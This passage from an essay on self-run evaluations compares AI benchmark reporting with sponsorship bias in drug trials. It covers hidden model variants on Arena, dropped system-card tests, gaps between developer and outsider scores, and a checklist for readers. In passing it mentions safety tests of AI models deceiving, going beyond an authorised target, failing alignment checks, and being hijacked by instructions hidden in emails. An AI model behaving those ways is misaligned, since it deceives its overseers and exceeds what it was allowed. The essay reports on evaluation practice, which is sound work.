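| 27 | 2.00 | 83.6% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 84.5% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 85.8% |

The first few extra attempts help the most. Going from one version to ten adds 2.8 points, while going from 100 to 1,000 adds only 1.3.

The table assumes that the errors are independent. Versions of one AI model usually share most of their training and answer the same questions, so their scores tend to be too high or too low together. If every pair of scores has correlation ρ, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, measured this correlation in a family of five related models. It was 0.46 when they allowed for chance in the choice of individual questions, and 0.92 when they also allowed for chance in the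 choice of whole subjects on one of the two tests. With correlations like these, the best score of 27 versions in the table would exceed the true score by 1.0 to 2.6 points instead of 3.6.

Yang and Chen also asked how many hidden attempts a developer could have made before a published lead was no longer distinguishable from chance. In their illustrative cases, a lead chosen from 27 related versions had to meet the same standard as one chosen from 5 to 19 independent attempts. But of the 394 leads they examined between neighbouring models on a public leaderboard, 391 were too small to distinguish from chance even if the developer had made only one attempt.

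A simple remedy, for a developer with enough questions, is to choose the winner on one half of them and report its score on the other half, where the lucky errors don't carry over. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) tried this on simulated benchmarks and found that it removed nearly all of the inflation in the winner's score, leaving 0.06 percentage points on average. The reported score is noisier, though, because it rests on fewer questions. A different statistical correction was the most accurate overall, cutting the typical error in the winner's score from 1.97 points to 1.55.

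If the versions really differ, picking the best one is partly good engineering. Suppose true quality and random error each have a standard deviation of 10 points across the 27 versions. The top-scoring version will score about 28 points above the average. Half of that lead is real, and the other half will disappear in a new test.

### Meta's 27 private variants

The best-known dispute over this practice concerns Chatbot Arena, since renamed LM Arena and then Arena. Visitors to the site type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings. A 100-point lead predicts that voters will prefer the higher-rated model about 64% of the time.

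In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (April 2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues reported that a few companies had tested many models on Chatbot Arena under false names and then published the score of only one. They counted 27 private variants from Meta shortly before it released its Llama 4 models. Meta had another 16 on the site's separate leaderboard for images. They also counted ten from Google between January and March, and found none from academic laboratories.

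Eight of the 13 authors worked at Cohere, an AI company whose own models compete on the leaderboard. The paper discloses this and says the study grew out of the company's frustration at how rarely the site showed Cohere's models to voters. TechCrunch noted that the count of private variants relied on asking each model who made it, and models can answer incorrectly. But Sara Hooker, the senior author from Cohere, said the site's organisers did not dispute the preliminary findings when she shared them.

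Singh and colleagues estimated the benefit of private testing by simulation. They report a gain of about 100 points for ten variants in the paper's summary but about 50 points for 20 in the main text, and these figures are hard to reconcile. They also ran a real test, submitting two identical copies of one of Cohere's models without telling the organisers. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

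The 17-point gap between the identical copies was due to chance. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points either way, which implies a standard deviation of about ten. If Meta's 27 variants had been equally good and had received similar numbers of votes, the best would have scored about 20 points too high. That is enough to pass several rivals on a crowded leaderboard, but far less than 100 points. The 38-point gap between the two different versions is probably too large to be due to chance alone.

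### The organisers' reply and the later rules

Arena replied that the simulation was unrelated to its real data, because the researchers had picked the spread of scores arbitrarily. It estimated the real benefit at about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes each. It also said that the identical copies' scores had overlapping margins of error, that its policy on private testing had been public since March 2024, and that any company could test models privately. Arena counted nine unreleased models that Cohere had tested in 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI had.

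The 11 points are plausible. With 3,000 votes, a rating's standard deviation is roughly six points by a textbook formula, so the best of 50 equally good models would gain about 14 points by luck. Arena also argued, correctly, that the benefit fades as new visitors vote on the released model, but this takes time. If the early votes still count towards the rating, the gain from luck halves only once the model has received as many new votes as old ones.

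Private variants can still give a developer an advantage after new votes come in, because each variant also collects visitors' questions, which the developer can train on. Singh and colleagues found that adding data from the site to a model's training raised its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on a benchmark built from similar questions. Arena objected that this benchmark has only 500 questions and uses an AI model as the judge, so the gain on the live site could be quite different.

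Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every private score permanently and to limit each company to a small number of variants, such as three at a time. Arena instead promised to label a score provisional until 2,000 new votes came in, if the company had tested more than ten models in parallel. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, extends the label to any model first tested anonymously, until it has "enough" new votes. Companies may still test several variants, see the results privately and withdraw a model before its test ends. Such testing is widespread, and LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reports more than 300 tests of unreleased models alongside about 400 public ones.

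These rules deal reasonably well with luck, but readers still can't tell whether a company's top model was its only attempt or its thirtieth, which matters for judging how good its models usually are.

### A test that disappeared from a system card

Dropping a test is easier to detect, because the earlier reports remain online. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February, included MRCR, which tests whether a model can reproduce the answer to a particular one of several nearly identical requests in a very long conversation. Opus 4.6 scored 91.9% on conversations of up to 256,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read. Its successor, Opus 4.7, scored 59.2% in April, compared with 79.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The long-context section of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8, published on 28 May, has no MRCR score and reports only GraphWalks, in which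 the model must trace connections through a large network.

| | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRCR, 256,000 tokens | 91.9 | 59.2 | Not given |
| GraphWalks search task, 256,000 tokens | 61.1 | 76.9 | 85.9 |

Anthropic kept GraphWalks, on which its models were improving, and dropped MRCR, on which they had got worse. Boris Cherny, the engineer behind the company's programming tool Claude Code, had explained the decision publicly after the release of Opus 4.7. He said that MRCR tricks the model by piling up distractors, which isn't how people use long documents, and that GraphWalks is a better guide to practical reasoning. He also said that Anthropic had been phasing MRCR out and had kept it in the Opus 4.7 card for the sake of honesty.

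The dates partly support him. He pointed out that Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, dated 7 April, had left MRCR out before the company published the poor score. Anthropic did publish that score, and its card for Opus 4.8 reports other setbacks, including weaker resistance to some attacks that hide instructions in the material a model reads. The drop may also have an innocent explanation. In *Opus 4.7 Part 2*, Mowshowitz wrote that, as he understood it, Opus 4.6 had reached its high score by thinking at great length, in a way that Opus 4.7 did not allow.

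On the other hand, MRCR was just as artificial in February, when Anthropic's model did well on it. The company could have known Opus 4.7's score internally by 7 April. None of this shows that the bad result caused the decision, but a customer who needs to find one passage among many similar ones can't learn from the long-context section whether Opus 4.8's score recovered. Anthropic could have reported the score once more, alongside Cherny's criticism of the test.

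Developers sometimes retire a test because models already do well on it. In its card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it introduced new tests of how models handle forbidden requests because its earlier ones had become "relatively saturated", meaning that models were scoring close to the maximum. Readers can check this against the earlier cards. OpenAI also gives older models' scores on the new tests, so readers can still compare one model with the next.

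### Which of a thousand runs to publish

A rule that developers must publish every test result would be hard to follow. An AI company may save hundreds of snapshots of a model during training and run dozens of tests on each, mostly to find bugs. Few readers could make sense of all the results, and engineers might run fewer tests if they knew every failure would become public. The FDA's rule is narrower because it covers trials in patients, which are expensive and few, and doesn't require companies to report every laboratory experiment.

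For a performance score, a fresh test removes much of the need to see the earlier runs. If a company picks one snapshot out of a thousand and then tests it once on new questions, luck in the selection doesn't inflate the new score, so the number of snapshots tried matters little. Readers do need that number if the published score comes from the same questions the company used to pick the snapshot.

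Retesting a model with new questions doesn't correct the bias from choosing which benchmarks to report. Suppose a company runs its final model on 40 benchmarks and reports only the 12 on which the model beats its rivals. Repeating those 12 with new questions would probably confirm most of the wins, but the results would still make the model look better overall than it is. The company should at least list every benchmark it ran on the final model, which would take half a page and reveal no trade secrets.

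Safety tests call for more disclosure, because a failure during development can be informative even if the final model passes. If a company repeatedly adjusts and retests an unsafe model without fixing it, the model may eventually pass by luck. A new test of that version would catch most of these cases, but readers would still want to know about the earlier failures, in case the adjustments had taught the model to pass the test without making it safer. According to Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8, the company tests several snapshots for dangerous abilities and considers the trend during training as well as the candidates for release. Publishing the worst result from those snapshots along with the final result would be a reasonable minimum.

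The company decides which run was the final test and which were practice, so it can call a bad result practice and run the test again. Drug regulators avoid this by receiving the plan before the trial starts. Before running its final tests, an AI company could similarly record which snapshot and benchmarks it will use.

### Vanished tests, missing attempts and changed versions

A reader can find dropped tests by listing those that appear in a product's previous report but not in its latest. A missing test is more suspicious if its last published score was poor than if it was close to the maximum. The developer's reason for dropping a test should be one that would also have applied when the product was doing well.

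A number of successes means little without the number of attempts. "Our system solved ten open problems" could describe 10 out of 12 or 10 out of 1,000, and phrases such as "up to 90%" or "our best run" also leave out the number of attempts. Developers can avoid this problem by reporting an average over a stated number of runs. Reporting the best run beside the average is also fine, as Anthropic does for one long programming test in the Opus 4.8 card.

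Developers may also test a different version from the one they release. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised a high Chatbot Arena rating for its Maverick model. The rating belonged to an experimental variant that Meta had adapted to please human voters and that the public could not download. This variant ranked second on the site, while the released version ranked about 32nd. Willison (2025) quotes the organisers as saying that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the variant was customised. Arena now requires companies that preview a model on the site to confirm in writing that the public will get the same one.

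Smaller differences are common and often harmless. According to a footnote in the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic measured one programming score on a nearly finished snapshot, and the released model did at least as well on comparable tests that Anthropic ran on both. A comment on the LessWrong post *the current sota model was released without safety evals* quotes a similar note from OpenAI's card for GPT-5. OpenAI did not repeat its safety tests for the Pro setting, which uses more computing power on each answer, because it considered the results for the ordinary setting "strong proxies". That reasoning is easier to accept for the model's politeness than for its ability to help someone make a weapon, which extra computing power might well increase.

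## How much self-run studies overstate results

Missing and misreported trials made the older antidepressants look about a third more effective in journals than in the FDA's files. That figure covers only one kind of distortion in one class of drugs. Researchers estimate the overall effect of letting companies run their own tests by comparing company-sponsored studies with studies funded by others. Drug research has decades of such comparisons, but AI research has only a few, nearly all from 2025 and 2026.

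### Seventy-five papers on drugs and devices

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin, Mintzes and colleagues, 2017), a review for the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, collected 75 papers that compared sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies funded in other ways. Sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report favourable efficacy results (95% confidence interval 17% to 37%) and 34% more likely to reach favourable conclusions (19% to 51%). The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for the results and low for the conclusions. Only four papers compared findings on side effects, too few to show whether sponsorship made a difference.

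Part of the problem was in how sponsored studies were written up, since their conclusions agreed with their own results 17% less often than those of other studies. On the usual checklist for trial quality, sponsored studies did as well as the rest on almost every item, and they did better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who took which drug. Lundh and colleagues concluded that standard quality assessments can't explain the industry's advantage.

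An earlier review, *Pharmaceutical industry sponsorship and research outcome and quality* (2003), found an odds ratio of 4.05 in favour of the sponsor. The effect seems far larger at least partly because it is given as an odds ratio, which exaggerates the difference between two percentages when the outcome is common. If 70% of independent studies favoured a drug, an odds ratio of 4.05 would mean that about 90% of sponsored ones did, which is only 1.29 times the share.

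Neither review shows how much of the difference is bias, because companies may test better drugs. Suppose that every trial is honest, and that strong drugs get a favourable result 80% of the time and weak ones 40%. If three-quarters of company trials test strong drugs, 70% of company trials will be favourable. If only three-eighths of other trials test strong drugs, 55% of those trials will be favourable. Company trials would then be 27% more likely to be favourable, the same difference as in the Cochrane review.

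### The same two drugs with different sponsors

*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compares trials that tested the same drugs against each other but had different funding. The drug company Wyeth launched the antidepressant Effexor in 1993 and spent the next decade and a half funding trials of it against Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of the three with other funding. Since all 17 trials compared the same two drugs, any good reason Wyeth had to think Effexor was better can't explain the difference.

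Chance could explain this split, since one at least this lopsided would turn up about 12% of the time if funding made no difference. Oostrom therefore repeated the comparison across 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics. She counted a drug as sponsored if its maker or marketer had funded the trial, employed one of the authors, posted the data on its website or appeared in the authors' list of conflicts of interest.

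Her figures for paroxetine, an antidepressant that several trials compared with a placebo, show how the method works:

| | Responded to paroxetine | Responded to placebo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker sponsored the trial | 47% | 31% | 16 points |
| Maker did not | 25% | 23% | 2 points |

Paroxetine's advantage over the placebo was 14 points larger in the sponsored trials. The difference between 47% and 25% is 22 points, but some of that has nothing to do with the drug, because patients in the sponsored trials also did better on the placebo. Oostrom made the same calculation for 42 combinations of drugs, and in 31 of them the drug's advantage was larger when it was sponsored.

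To combine the trials, she fitted an equation that amounts to this:

drug's advantage in a trial = its usual advantage in that pairing + β × sponsored + adjustments + chance

Here "sponsored" is 1 if the drug's maker was involved and 0 if not, and the adjustments account for the year of publication and the symptom scale. The coefficient β, the extra advantage associated with sponsorship, was 0.17 standard deviations. The average advantage across sponsored and unsponsored drugs was 0.35, so Oostrom describes a sponsored drug as looking 49% more effective. These standard deviations measure variation between groups of patients in different trials, so they aren't comparable with the effect sizes from the FDA's files, which use variation between individual patients. A sponsored drug was also 28 percentage points more likely to rank first in its trial, compared with an average likelihood of 39%.

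Oostrom found an effect of 39% when she compared company trials only with trials that no drug company had sponsored, and 83% when she compared trials sponsored by rival companies. A larger effect between rivals would be expected if each company favours its own drug, because the distortions then push the results in opposite directions. But most of the evidence comes from antidepressants. The antipsychotic trials alone were too few to show a significant effect, even though sponsors' drugs had come out ahead in 90% of the abstracts that Heres and colleagues collected.

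Timing could have produced some of the effect. Companies tend to run their trials early in a drug's life, and the early results of a drug that wins approval may be partly due to luck, which later trials won't repeat. Restricting the analysis to trials published after approval reduced the effect by about 15%.

### Missing trials explain more than trial design

Oostrom attributes most of the sponsorship effect to publication bias. She had results from 77 unpublished trials, and among sponsored drugs a good result raised the chance of publication much more than it did among unsponsored ones. But many other trials have left no results at all. To estimate how many, she looked up 163 antidepressant trials that researchers had registered between 2006 and 2010. Her data contained results for only 23% of them, so she assumed that there were about four trials for every one she could see. How much publication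 bias explains depends on how she filled in the rest:

| Assumption | Reduction in the sponsorship effect |
|---|---|
| Each known unpublished trial counts once | 20% |
| Each known unpublished trial stands for four | about 50% |
| Every known trial stands for four, and all the missing ones resemble the unpublished ones | about 90% |

Half is easier to defend than nine-tenths, since the last row counts each of the unpublished trials 19 times. Researchers may also have abandoned some of the registered trials before getting any results, which would leave fewer results to hide. Oostrom herself calls this a back-of-the-envelope exercise with large margins of error.

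She found little sign that sponsors designed their trials more favourably. Among trials comparing the same pair of drugs, sponsored and other trials were similar in length, dose, number of patients, and the patients' sex and initial severity. Adjusting for all the recorded differences lowered the sponsorship effect only from 0.17 to 0.16. In a separate test, she estimated how well each drug should have done given the design of its trials, and design accounted for 4% of the sponsorship effect. But the confidence interval ran from −38% to 45%, so favourable design could still account for almost half.

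These tests cover only the features that trial reports record, so they leave out how closely doctors monitored the patients, what other illnesses the patients had, and how willing they were to keep taking the pills. A sponsor that knew which patients suited its drug could have used any of these to favor it.

Oostrom also deliberately excluded any advantage that a company gets from choosing a weak rival, by comparing only trials of the same drugs. She found separately that sponsors do choose weaker comparison drugs, so the 49% may understate how much a doctor is misled by reading that a new drug beat its competitor. The rival drug's dose, which worried Heres and colleagues, could mislead the doctor further where the trial reports don't give enough detail to adjust for it.

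By Oostrom's rough calculation, regulators would approve 10% fewer psychiatric drugs if they discounted sponsored results properly, and doctors would write 8% to 18% fewer prescriptions. Some doctors already discount company-funded trials, so the actual change would probably be smaller.

### The effect of pre-registration

Leading medical journals began to refuse unregistered trials in 2005. Oostrom found a significantly smaller sponsorship effect in trials published after that year than in earlier ones. The effect was also smaller in registered trials than in unregistered ones, but that difference was significant only at the 10% level, not the usual 5%.

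Registration is a plausible cause, because a company finds it harder to hide a trial that is publicly known. But only 12% of the treatment groups in the sample came from registered trials, and those trials took place on average about ten years later than the others. In the meantime, the 2007 US law had also required companies to post results, and attitudes to secrecy had changed. Oostrom acknowledges that she can't separate these causes. Registration doesn't guarantee publication, since the 163 trials with so few visible results were all registered.

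### Developers' and outsiders' scores for the same AI model

Repeating an AI benchmark costs far less than repeating a drug trial, so an outsider can often run the same model on the same questions as the developer. *Close, But How Close?* (Donahue, 2026) compared developers' scores with outsiders' scores for the same models, using 194 pairs of scores across 15 benchmarks. The developers' scores were 5.0 percentage points higher on average. SPAR, the research fellowship that supported the project, gives a 95% confidence interval of 3.51 to 6.55 points. The gap did not differ significantly between American and Chinese companies.

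A five-point gap is large on a leaderboard, but the estimate is shaky. SPAR's *Methodology* says that a language model did much of the matching, and it lists 27 problems found in an audit of the study, including a bias in the choice of model versions. The pairs also varied in quality, and the lowest grade went to those in which the developer and the outsider had explicitly used different methods. The same page presents a gap of 0.2 points as typical of the average, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 5.0.

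The research institute Epoch AI reached a more favourable conclusion from a smaller comparison. It used GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult multiple-choice science questions, and took the best model it had tested from each of eight developers. Epoch AI reports these scores:

| Model | Reported score | Epoch AI's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 |
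| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic overstatement is rare. But each test could detect only gaps of at least about four to six points, so it would have missed a small, consistent exaggeration. Pooling the results for seven of the models gives an average difference of 1.1 points in the developers' favour, with a margin of error of roughly two points. This excludes Mistral, which had not published its own score, so its figure came from an outside tester that the company endorsed. The true average could be zero, but it is unlikely to be as high as five.

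The two studies can both be right. A developer can gain less from a clever harness on a multiple-choice test than on a long programming task, and Donahue's 15 benchmarks cover more than one kind of test. Scores on GPQA Diamond have sometimes differed, too. Anthropic reported 65% for a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, while Epoch AI got an average of 55% over 16 runs and attributed the difference to settings.

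Unlike the drug studies, these comparisons don't show whether the developer's score or the outsider's is more accurate. An outsider who runs a model with a poor prompt or too little computing time will underestimate it, so the developer's higher score may better reflect what the model can do. But a customer who uses the default settings may get results closer to the outsider's.

A developer's score can be inflated even when an outside evaluator gets the same score. If the model memorised the questions during training, it will score too high in both tests.

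### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

In the best-known case, OpenAI announced in December 2024 that its o3 model had solved over 25% of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that OpenAI had paid for. Epoch AI tested the released model the following April and found that it solved about 10%.

The released version of o3 used less computing power than the one OpenAI had tested in December, and OpenAI may also have used a better harness. The questions also differed, with 180 problems in the November 2024 version of the benchmark and 290 in the version Epoch AI used.

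The new questions probably can't account for the whole drop. A score of 25% on 180 problems means 45 correct answers. If the larger set included all the old problems, the same model with the same setup would have scored at least 45 out of 290, or 15.5%, even if it had failed every new one. In that case, differences in computing power or the harness must explain the rest of the drop.

The results OpenAI published in December included a lower-bound score that matched Epoch AI's, BusinessGhana reported. Both scores could therefore be accurate, but OpenAI had announced the higher one, which came from a setup customers could not buy. Anyone who expected the released model to solve a quarter of the problems would have overestimated it by a factor of about two and a half.

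OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 98% on FrontierMath's hardest tier, so the benchmark no longer leaves much room for a dispute of that size.

### Different benchmarks, different rankings

Which benchmarks a developer reports can matter more than how it runs them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body within NIST, evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 in May 2026. DeepSeek's own figures showed V4 to be about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which had been out for about two months. CAISI ran its own tests and found V4 similar to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

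DeepSeek and CAISI used different benchmarks, and some of CAISI's are not public. DeepSeek may have picked tests that suited its model, or the model may have seen some of the public questions in training. CAISI's selection could also have happened to expose V4's weak points, and a US agency is not a neutral party in a technological contest with China. The six-month difference therefore shows how much the ranking depends on who selects the tests, but not how much of the difference is due to DeepSeek exaggerating.

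Sometimes the developer has published no figure to compare. When CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, it tested how easily attackers could hijack the model with instructions hidden in emails and documents. The developer had published no results on this. A study of matched scores would leave the test out, although a buyer might care more about it than about any score the developer did publish.

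### Most scores have nothing to compare them with

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) compiles about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. Only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs. The other 1.8% are probably not a representative sample, because outsiders tend to retest famous models on popular benchmarks, where developers have the most reason to expect a check.

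Where several organisations had reported the same measure, 94 of 181 sets of scores differed by more than 5%. These differences show disagreement but don't establish exaggeration, and some are due to chance. Their causes are hard to trace because developers rarely publish their settings. Reuel and colleagues checked 180 combinations that both a developer and an outsider had tested for basic details, such as the limit on the length of the model's answers. The outsiders reported 16.6% of these details and the developers reported none.

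Developers seldom include third-party evaluations in their own reports. Only eight of 40 technical reports on models with downloadable weights contained any, according to *The novelty exposed* (2026). In 22 of the 40, the developer copied some or all of its rivals' scores from other reports, so the scores it compared may come from different test conditions.

The evidence for AI is much weaker than for drugs. An average gap of one to five points is a reasonable guess for well-known models on popular benchmarks, but nobody has compared enough repeated tests of AI models to separate the developer's influence from differences in setup, as Oostrom did for antidepressants.

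### When a developer's own tests delay or stop a release

Developers sometimes get bad results from their own evaluations and act on them. In August 2026, OpenAI ran internal hacking tests on its forthcoming Astra model and said it could not rule out "critical" capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules.

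OpenAI confirmed in September that it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to Reuters, it had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI's own evaluation therefore led it to drop a launch planned for October.

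These decisions are evidence against the idea that self-run tests exist only to impress customers. The August announcement could have been partly advertising, since warning that a model may be dangerously good at hacking also promotes its abilities. That explanation doesn't work for GPT-6.1 Astra, which failed on its behaviour.

Two cases from one company can't show how often a bad result changes a decision. Outsiders hear about a shelved model when the company confirms it or somebody talks to a reporter, but they may never learn of a test with worrying results if the company released the model anyway. A company can also be strict about what it releases and still choose flattering benchmarks for the launch. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra after the extra safety testing, then announced it with a near-perfect puzzle score from a harness adapted to its own models.

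## What a reader can check, and how well the checks work

Most readers of a drug trial report or a system card can't repeat the test, but they can check every report against the same questions. A poor or missing answer is a sign that the design or the reporting may have favoured the developer.

| Question | Where to look | What an acceptable answer contains |
|---|---|---|
| Which cases did the developer leave out? | Methods section, flow chart, footnotes | Number of cases at the start and end, with the reason and timing of each exclusion |
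| Is the tested task the advertised one? | Description of the test, beside the advertising claim | The same inputs, conditions and decision as in the claimed use |
| Could the product have met the test cases before? | Dates of the test and of the training data | Cases newer than the product, or a check for memorised answers |
| Is the rival strong and current? | Comparison table, chart legend | The best available alternative, and the source of its score |
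| Did the rival get equal treatment? | Doses, settings, footnotes to charts | The recommended dose, or the same attempts, tools and harness for every model |
| In a test for danger, did the tester try hard enough? | Section on elicitation | Safeguards off, good tools, many attempts, and a reason to think the model did its best |
| How common are false alarms? | Main results table | False positive rate and detection rate for one version at one threshold |
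| What did the developer divide by? | Small print beside the percentage | Counts of errors, flags and people or prompts screened, and a realistic base rate |
| How much data lies behind "zero errors" or "no difference"? | Sample sizes, confidence intervals | Number of trials and errors, and the largest rate or gap the test could have missed |
| Who chose and paid the reviewer? | Acknowledgements, disclosure statement | Names, payment, dates, access, and a right to publish without approval |
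| Who graded the answers? | Grading instructions, appendix | The grader's identity and its agreement with independent human graders |
| How many attempts came before this result? | Methods section, words such as "best" and "up to" | Number of versions and runs, with an average or a fresh test |
| Did the developer name its tests and measures in advance? | Registry number, link to a plan | A dated public plan that matches the results |
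| Has a test disappeared since the last report? | Contents lists of both reports | A reason that would also have applied when the scores were good |
| Do customers get the version in the test? | Model names, footnotes on snapshots | Results for the released version, or evidence that the difference is harmless |

### Why a report can pass and still mislead

Medical researchers have used similar lists for decades. The standard tools for judging risk of bias cover items such as whether researchers assigned patients at random, kept them from knowing which drug they took, and accounted for those who dropped out. The Cochrane review of industry sponsorship found that company-sponsored studies did about as well as others on such items but still favoured the sponsor more often. The tools mostly cover how well researchers carried out a trial, so they can miss flaws in its design, such as giving the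 rival drug at half its proper dose.

The table includes questions about the rival's dose and missing results, but a reader may be unable to answer them. Oostrom roughly estimated that, for psychiatric drugs, unpublished trials explained far more of the sponsors' advantage than the design features recorded in trial reports did. Even a doctor who read every published report carefully would have found little to object to, because much of the problem lay in unpublished trials.

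A checklist can also give credit for text that contains no useful information. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Of these, 498 had a model card and 376 had what the researchers counted as safety-specific fields. But the safety sections often consisted of a general warning that the model might produce harmful content, with no supporting test and no example of a failure. The number of times a model was downloaded had practically no relation to how many safety terms its card contained.

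### Which checks need more than the report

A reader can answer the questions about exclusions, equal settings, false alarms, denominators, sample sizes and graders from the report alone. For example, anyone reading the Western Australian police's page could have caught the wrong denominator with one division. These checks take minutes and catch careless work as well as slanted work. But they depend on the developer telling the truth, because a reader can't tell an invented count of excluded cases from a real one.

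A reader needs a second document to answer other questions. A trial registry shows which outcomes a company planned to measure, a rival's report shows the score the rival claimed, and a payment database can reveal fees that a disclosure statement left out. These records also have gaps. For example, a registry may list a planned trial, but the results may never appear.

For AI, earlier system cards are the easiest outside record to use because they stay online, but comparing them can be awkward. The contents page of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) lists "Coding Deception" and "Broken Search Tool". The November card for GPT-6.2 lists "Blocker Deception", and the titles don't show whether this is a new test or a new name for an old one. A reader who compared only the titles could wrongly accuse OpenAI of dropping a test. Older cards also don't help when a test is new. For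 the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a very hard task would go beyond its authorised target, so readers had no earlier published scores to compare with the 0% it announced.

A reader can't tell from public documents how many practice runs a company did in private, which benchmarks it tried once and never mentioned, or which hard cases it decided not to collect. Evolv's part in drafting the report on its weapons scanner became public only because a trade publication obtained the emails. A leak, a lawsuit or a records request can expose such things, but a buyer can't rely on one happening. A buyer can sometimes ask for a new test on cases the developer has never seen, which keeps many of the hidden choices from affecting the result but doesn't reveal them.

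### Tells have false positives

A tell is a test for slanted reports, so it's useful only if it appears more often in slanted reports than in honest ones.

Missing settings are weak evidence that a report is slanted, because they are so common. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of about 50,000 AI results lacked at least one setting that an outsider would need to repeat the test. Suppose that half of all reports are slanted, and that a setting is missing from 98% of slanted reports and 95% of honest ones. A reader who notices a missing setting should then raise the probability that the report is slanted from 50% to only 51%.

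A rarer sign can be much more informative. Suppose that 20% of slanted reports drop a test straight after a poor score without giving a reason, but only 4% of honest ones do. The likelihood ratio is 5, so seeing this sign raises the probability that a report is slanted from 50% to 83%. If only one report in ten is slanted, the same sign raises the probability from 10% to 36%, and the report is still more likely to be honest than slanted. In either case, the sign's absence is only weak evidence of honesty, since 80% of slanted reports don't show it.

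Asking 15 questions also produces false alarms. If an honest report has a 10% chance of a poor answer to each question, and a slanted report a 30% chance, the results are:

| Poor answers | Honest reports | Slanted reports | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 79% | 99.5% | 1.3 |
| At least three | 18% | 87% | 4.7 |
| At least four | 6% | 70% | 12.7 |

In this calculation, one poor answer is almost no evidence that an evaluation was designed to look good, but four are strong evidence. The calculation assumes that the answers are independent, which real ones aren't. For example, a small laboratory may have no outside reviewer, no human graders and only one run of each test, and so get three poor answers, simply because it has no money. The fairest comparison is with honest reports of the same kind and length.

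A result that fails a check can be uninformative even if the failure gives no reason to distrust the developer. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists two solved problems in black hole physics among the models' achievements before release. The sentence doesn't give the number of problems that engineers tried. Launch announcements rarely include this number, so the omission isn't a sign of bad faith, but without it a physicist can't tell how often the models would succeed on a new problem.

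Warning signs also become less reliable as developers learn about them. A developer with something to hide can add a registry number or a paragraph on limitations as easily as an honest one can. Reuel and colleagues worry that a developer could present complete paperwork in their own database as proof of a good test. Evidence that is harder to fake, such as the full set of graded results or an outsider's repeat of the test, should remain more reliable.

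### What AI reports disclose

That 96.5% comes from the Evaluation Cards database, which collects AI test results from leaderboards, testing software and volunteers, and flags what each record leaves out. (An earlier proposal with almost the same name, EvalCards, is a reporting format and doesn't collect results.)

A reader who doubts a score usually has no score from another party to compare it with, because 98.2% of the database's pairs of model and benchmark have results from only one party. That party is usually not the developer. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, has 213 results in the database from 19 organisations, and only 27 of them come from OpenAI. The developer is the only source for 0.8% of the pairs for safety benchmarks, 12.5% for general ones and 15.1% for agentic ones, in which a model carries out a task over many steps.

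On the 180 pairs that both had tested, outsiders reported 16.6% of the basic details and developers reported 0.0%. This comparison covers only temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, and maximum answer length. For agentic benchmarks, the minimum list also includes the evaluation plan and the limits on the run, and no record in the database included either.

The 0.0% describes what reached the database, which may be less than what developers published. If a developer printed a setting in a footnote and nobody copied it into the database, the field is blank. The database also imports results from several common testing programs that log their settings, which probably helps the outsiders who use them. Some reasoning models don't let users choose a temperature, so a blank temperature field is harmless for them. The two fields also omit details that often matter more.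 xAI could have filled in both for its Grok 3 chart without revealing that the model's score came from 64 attempts at each question.

The median benchmark in the database has only three of its 28 documentation fields filled in (10.7%). This is less worrying than it looks, because the figure is low mostly due to missing cards. A program writes these descriptions of benchmarks from published sources, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks have one yet. Among the benchmarks used for GPT-5, those with a card scored 93% for completeness and the rest 11%. It is more worrying that no benchmark's record links to a plan registered before the test, although here too a plan may exist that nobody has linked.

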